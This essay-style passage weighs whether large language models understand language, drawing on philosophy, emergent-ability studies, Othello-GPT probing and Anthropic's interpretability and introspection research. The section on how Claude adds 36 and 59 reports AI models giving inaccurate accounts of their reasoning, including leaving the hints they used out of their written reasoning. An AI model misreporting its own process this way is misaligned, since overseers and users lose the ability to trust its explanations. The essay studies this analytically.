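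To apply Gubelmann's criteria, we would look at what else the assistant can do with the word "promise". It should decline to promise good weather for the delivery. If the customer asks whether "it should be there by Friday" was a promise, it should explain why not. When the customer writes on Saturday that nothing has come, it should apologise for breaking a promise, not just note that its forecast was wrong. An old program that sent everyone the line "We promise to reply within 24 hours" could do none of this, but a current assistant can usually do all of it. By these criteria, the current assistant understands "promise", or comes close.

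Durt's distinction draws attention to the context outside the chat, which for this promise includes a warehouse that may have no lamps left and a customer who takes Friday off work to be at home. An assistant without access to the shop's systems is promising something it knows nothing about, but much of that problem disappears if it can check the stock and book the van first.

The assistant still doesn't answer for the promise as a person would. Nothing happens to it if the van fails to arrive, and the customer will blame the shop. Beran, in *Alone Together*, finds that conversations with chatbots lack the trust that underlies conversations between people. A customer may well rely on the assistant's promise, but they are trusting the shop.

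The law can supply some of the missing accountability. After a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued, in a passage on Simon Willison's weblog, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. This would give the customer somebody to complain to. But a shop's liability for what its assistant says isn't evidence that the assistant understands, since a "Satisfaction guaranteed" sign in the window can commit the shop too. A human clerk who makes promises for the shop can feel bad about breaking one and may refuse to make it. The assistant also composes promises for particular customers, but like the sign, it loses nothing if they are broken.

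A speaker may not have to be answerable for promises in order to understand them. A historian can know exactly what an oath of fealty committed a medieval vassal to, although she could not swear a binding one today, so it seems possible to understand a practice without being able to take part in it. A sceptic can reply that the historian understands the oath by comparison with promises she has made and broken herself, whereas an LLM has only read about promises. This is a stronger argument for requiring participation, because it doesn't require a speaker to take part in every practice she understands. But the sceptic still has to explain why descriptions of promising, however many and however detailed, could not give the same understanding as having promised something once.

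### AI as a cultural and social technology

Wittgenstein's idea also applies to the word "understand". In Causal Map's *Yes, it's ok to say that an AI understands what you say* (2025), a user complains that ChatGPT misunderstood "United" as Manchester United when he meant Sheffield United. A pedant objects that a set of matrices can't understand anything, but the pedant knew what the user meant by "misunderstood", so the user had used the word successfully.

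This is awkward for Gravestein, given his doubts about the word "learning". If engineers say "learning" and know what they mean by it, the word has a legitimate use. His best reply is that people outside the field hear the same word and expect what it usually implies. A customer who hears that an assistant "understands" may assume it will remember their complaint tomorrow.

The subtitle of Gravestein's November 2025 dialogue, *A Conversation Between A Philosopher and an AI Researcher*, describes AI as "a new kind of cultural and social technology". The phrase probably comes from an article in *Science* by the psychologist Alison Gopnik with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. According to the podcast episode *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, they argue that we should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and see them as this kind of technology. It is unclear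 from the subtitle whether Gravestein agrees, or which of his two speakers he sides with.

In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik compares AI models to writing, print, libraries and Wikipedia, which all give people access to information that others created. The literary scholar Ted Underwood says that cultural technologies, such as language itself, transmit and enact patterns of behaviour. He regards this as a somewhat more positive view than calling the models parrots, which makes sense because people value libraries even though libraries don't understand their books.

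Calling an LLM a cultural technology describes its role in society but not what goes on inside it, so we can still ask whether it understands, even if asking this of a library seems to be a mistake. A schoolteacher also passes on what other people discovered, and she understands it. The comparison with a library is also weakest on the point most relevant to understanding, because a library doesn't compose answers to questions that nobody has asked before.

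Gravestein would not have to change his position much to adopt this view. In April 2024 he already described LLMs as remixing knowledge from their training data, which is close to Gopnik's idea that they give people access to what others have created. In the same essay he suggested, half-jokingly, that we will have reached artificial general intelligence when an AI starts its own religion. Such an AI would be creating culture, whereas a library or a printing press only passes it on.

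## Do capable models understand, or only predict text?

Neither of two undisputed facts about LLMs is enough to show whether they understand. Some people infer that they do because they perform well on many tasks, and others infer that they don't because developers trained them to predict text. But Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that only looks up stored replies, would perform well too, and a training task doesn't determine how a system ends up doing it. Natural selection, for example, favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people use those brains to do geometry.

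### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Part of the excitement about LLMs came from how suddenly some of their abilities appeared. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), where scores rose sharply. In another test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, but a version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion did better. This could be read as a sign that models began to understand words somewhere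 between those two sizes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and the test gives a point only if all five are right. If a model has probability *p* of getting each token right, and errors are independent, its chance of getting the point is *p*⁵.

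| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

A model family that improves steadily from the first row to the last seems to go from hopeless to good. On a test of 20 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about half the time. If the test counted wrong tokens instead, the same progress would look gradual.

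Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens, the jump disappeared, and when they asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

Counting wrong tokens is an odd way to mark arithmetic, though. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7000. Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right option on multiple-choice exams, and found that performance still improved abruptly once the training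 penalty fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in random details of their training, and found that their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. So the scoring explains some of the jumps, but probably not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness as contested.

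The dispute over whether language ability improved suddenly or gradually as models grew has little bearing on whether they understand language. One child may grasp long division in an afternoon and another over a term, and both can end up understanding it. The larger models used language more competently than the smaller ones either way, and researchers need other evidence to find out how they did it.

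### GPT-4 and the stack of eggs

The claims became bolder after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had evaluated the model during its development and reported their findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Although the title doesn't mention limitations, Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), with Bubeck as its first guest, introduced the paper as a study of GPT-4's capabilities and limitations that found "sparks" of artificial general intelligence.

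In one test, Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. This is much like the octopus's problem with the sticks and the bear, and GPT-4 handled it well. The list is strange enough that GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the answer, although nobody outside OpenAI could search the training text to check. The test is good evidence of competent use, and it shows that text can teach a model something about how eggs behave under a laptop, which is more than the octopus story would suggest.

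In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, answered the title question "Yes and no". He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had surveyed AI researchers on whether these models understand, and he wasn't sure that those who said yes had the same concept of understanding as those who said no. He said that people reason about a moving object using a model of physics underneath their language, and that GPT-4 has no such model. One might be hidden in the text it was trained on, he said, but GPT-4 doesn't use it, and would "confabulate" if asked which physics it had relied on.

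Krakauer's claims are about what happens inside the model, so a good answer about eggs can't refute them. It also can't refute Gravestein's view in *The Intelligence Paradox*, published a year later, that the fluency of systems like GPT-4 leads people to overestimate them. He cites Sam Altman's 2022 warning that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness".

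Gravestein discusses *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), in which Floridi and Nobre argue that AI and the brain sciences have borrowed each other's vocabulary. AI researchers describe computers as brains with psychological properties, while brain scientists describe minds as biological computers. After enough borrowing, it sounds natural to say that a machine thinks and that a person is a machine. They add that some people know better and exploit the confusion, often for money.

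This is a good reason not to trust one's first impression of a chatbot. It explains why people might believe that GPT-4 understands even if it didn't, but they might also believe it if it did. The argument works better for conversation than for the tests above, because good phrasing doesn't make a wrong sum right. Gravestein's claim that an LLM can only "reproduce and remix" its training data goes further and can be tested, because it is about what the model does rather than what people think of it.

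### A board inside the network

The clearest early test used a board game instead of language. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote 20 million games of random legal moves as lists of squares, such as C4 or H6, and trained a small GPT-style network only to predict the next square. The training data never stated that there was a board, that there were two players or that C4 is next to B4.

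The network, Othello-GPT, learned to make legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have done this by memorising games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked inside the network for a representation of the board, using a probe, a small separate program that learns to read information from a network's internal activity. The probe tried to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself.

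A probe might detect a pattern that the network does not use in its predictions. To check this, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe read a single disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed in line with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which was simpler than recording it as black or white. This makes sense, because the network has to predict a legal move for whoever's turn it is, whatever their colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these models also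 learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT literally only predicts text, but it does so by keeping track of the board, which the text never describes. This is strong evidence that a model trained on a simple task need not use shallow methods. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. Tracking the board is a good example of what they call state-of-the-world understanding, which is an internal representation of how things currently stand. The other two are having something like concepts and grasping a principle that unifies many facts.

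The result is weaker evidence about language. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas a customer's message about a soaked parcel leaves out nearly everything about the parcel. The experiment also doesn't help much with reference, because nothing connects the network's "C4" to any particular board. The same lists would describe a game that people played with cups on a tiled floor. Krakauer was wrong if he meant that such a network could not have a model of anything underneath its tokens, but the experiment doesn't settle whether GPT-4 had one for eggs.

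### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Krakauer also claimed that a model would make up an account of its own reasoning. Gravestein's *LLMs Are Unreliable Narrators*, published on 14 April 2025, is probably about something similar. The title and subtitle don't identify which Anthropic study he discusses, but the company had published two in the previous three weeks that fit.

The earlier one, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, came out on 27 March. Anthropic wanted to know, among other things, whether the steps that Claude writes down are the steps it actually takes. The researchers traced which internal patterns influenced which others while Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on a prompt. One prompt was the sum 36 + 59, which the model answered correctly without writing out any steps. Inside, two processes ran side by side:

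1. One estimated the size of the answer, and put it at around 92.
2. The other dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of calculating them.

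Claude's answer was correct, and so was the school method it described. Its only mistake was about how it had reached the answer, which isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't understand addition. People often don't know how they do things either. English speakers say "a big red lamp" and not "a red big lamp", and most of them can't say how they choose the order, but nobody doubts that they understand the words.

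The example does take away one kind of evidence for understanding. Teachers ask pupils to show their working because a pupil who can explain the steps has usually followed them. A good explanation from Claude shows only that it can produce good explanations, and checking whether it describes what happened requires looking inside the model. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) makes a similar point about written reasoning, which sounds like a tutor talking to a student. This matters in practice for a designer like Gravestein, because if a customer asks why an assistant refused a refund, its explanation may be clear, polite and unrelated to the real cause.

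The model's method is less elegant than the one taught in school. Beckmann and Queloz argue that LLMs can achieve all three of their kinds of understanding, but through many mechanisms running in parallel and without the human preference for a single principle. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports on a brain imaging study that used sentences like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that when meaning depends on word order, LLMs organise it quite differently from people. Gravestein could cite both findings to support his view that humans and machines work in different ways. But neither finding shows that models don't understand, since a model can organise the two sentences in an unfamiliar way and still correctly identify who was bitten in each.

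The same research counts against a crude version of the claim that models only predict the next word. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, it picked candidate rhymes before starting the second line, then wrote towards one of them. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits. Claude seems to have some concepts that don't belong to any one language, which we would hope to find in a system that knows what words in different languages have in common.

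Anthropic's other study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, came out on 3 April. The researchers gave models hints to the answers and found that the models often didn't mention the hints in their written reasoning. Anthropic noticed that in these cases the written reasoning had seldom helped the model reach its answer, so the researchers trained Claude on harder maths and coding problems, where it would need the reasoning more. This made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains levelled off.

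### Can a model notice its own states?

A model that makes up its explanations might still have some access to what goes on inside it. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers tested this directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Orland (2025) discusses in *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes*. They found the pattern of activity that goes with a particular concept, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

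*Anthropic study reveals AIs can't reliably explain their own thoughts* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, recognised the planted concept about 20% of the time. The researchers concluded that "failures of introspection remain the norm". But the concept did not appear anywhere in the conversation, so a model that names it correctly can't have got it from the text. The ability seems real but too unreliable to depend on.

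These experiments come closest to the sense of "understand" that involves experience, but they show little about it. Some philosophers distinguish having an experience from having information available to many parts of a mind at once, which Ned Block calls access consciousness. A model that detects a planted concept may have a little access consciousness. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that if thinking and understanding depend on consciousness at all, they depend only on this kind. He explicitly doesn't assume that there is anything it is like to be an AI. If he is right, a model could understand a joke without finding it funny, and the introspection results would matter mainly as evidence about the model's self-knowledge.

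### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The model performance under debate has changed a great deal since GPT-4. In November 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude". The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

The proof is hard to reconcile with Gravestein's description of LLMs as mimicry with near-perfect recall. No training text contained it, so Claude can't have recalled it. Human mathematicians also build proofs from results they have learned, and people don't call that mimicry, so the same standard should apply if Claude remixed known mathematics. The proof does not show that an AI can make discoveries on its own, which Gravestein also demands, because Alpöge and Claude worked together.

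The proof is about as strong as evidence of competent use can be, at least for mathematical language. The lack of a body also matters less here than it did with the lamp, because there is no prime number to see or pick up, and "prime" seems to get most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "debt" does. The proof can't show how Claude arrived at it, because the same lines would be valid whatever their source.

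Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a research report has picked out the most important finding. One could argue that knowing which finding matters is close to what people mean by understanding a subject, and that a proof is only indirect evidence of such understanding.
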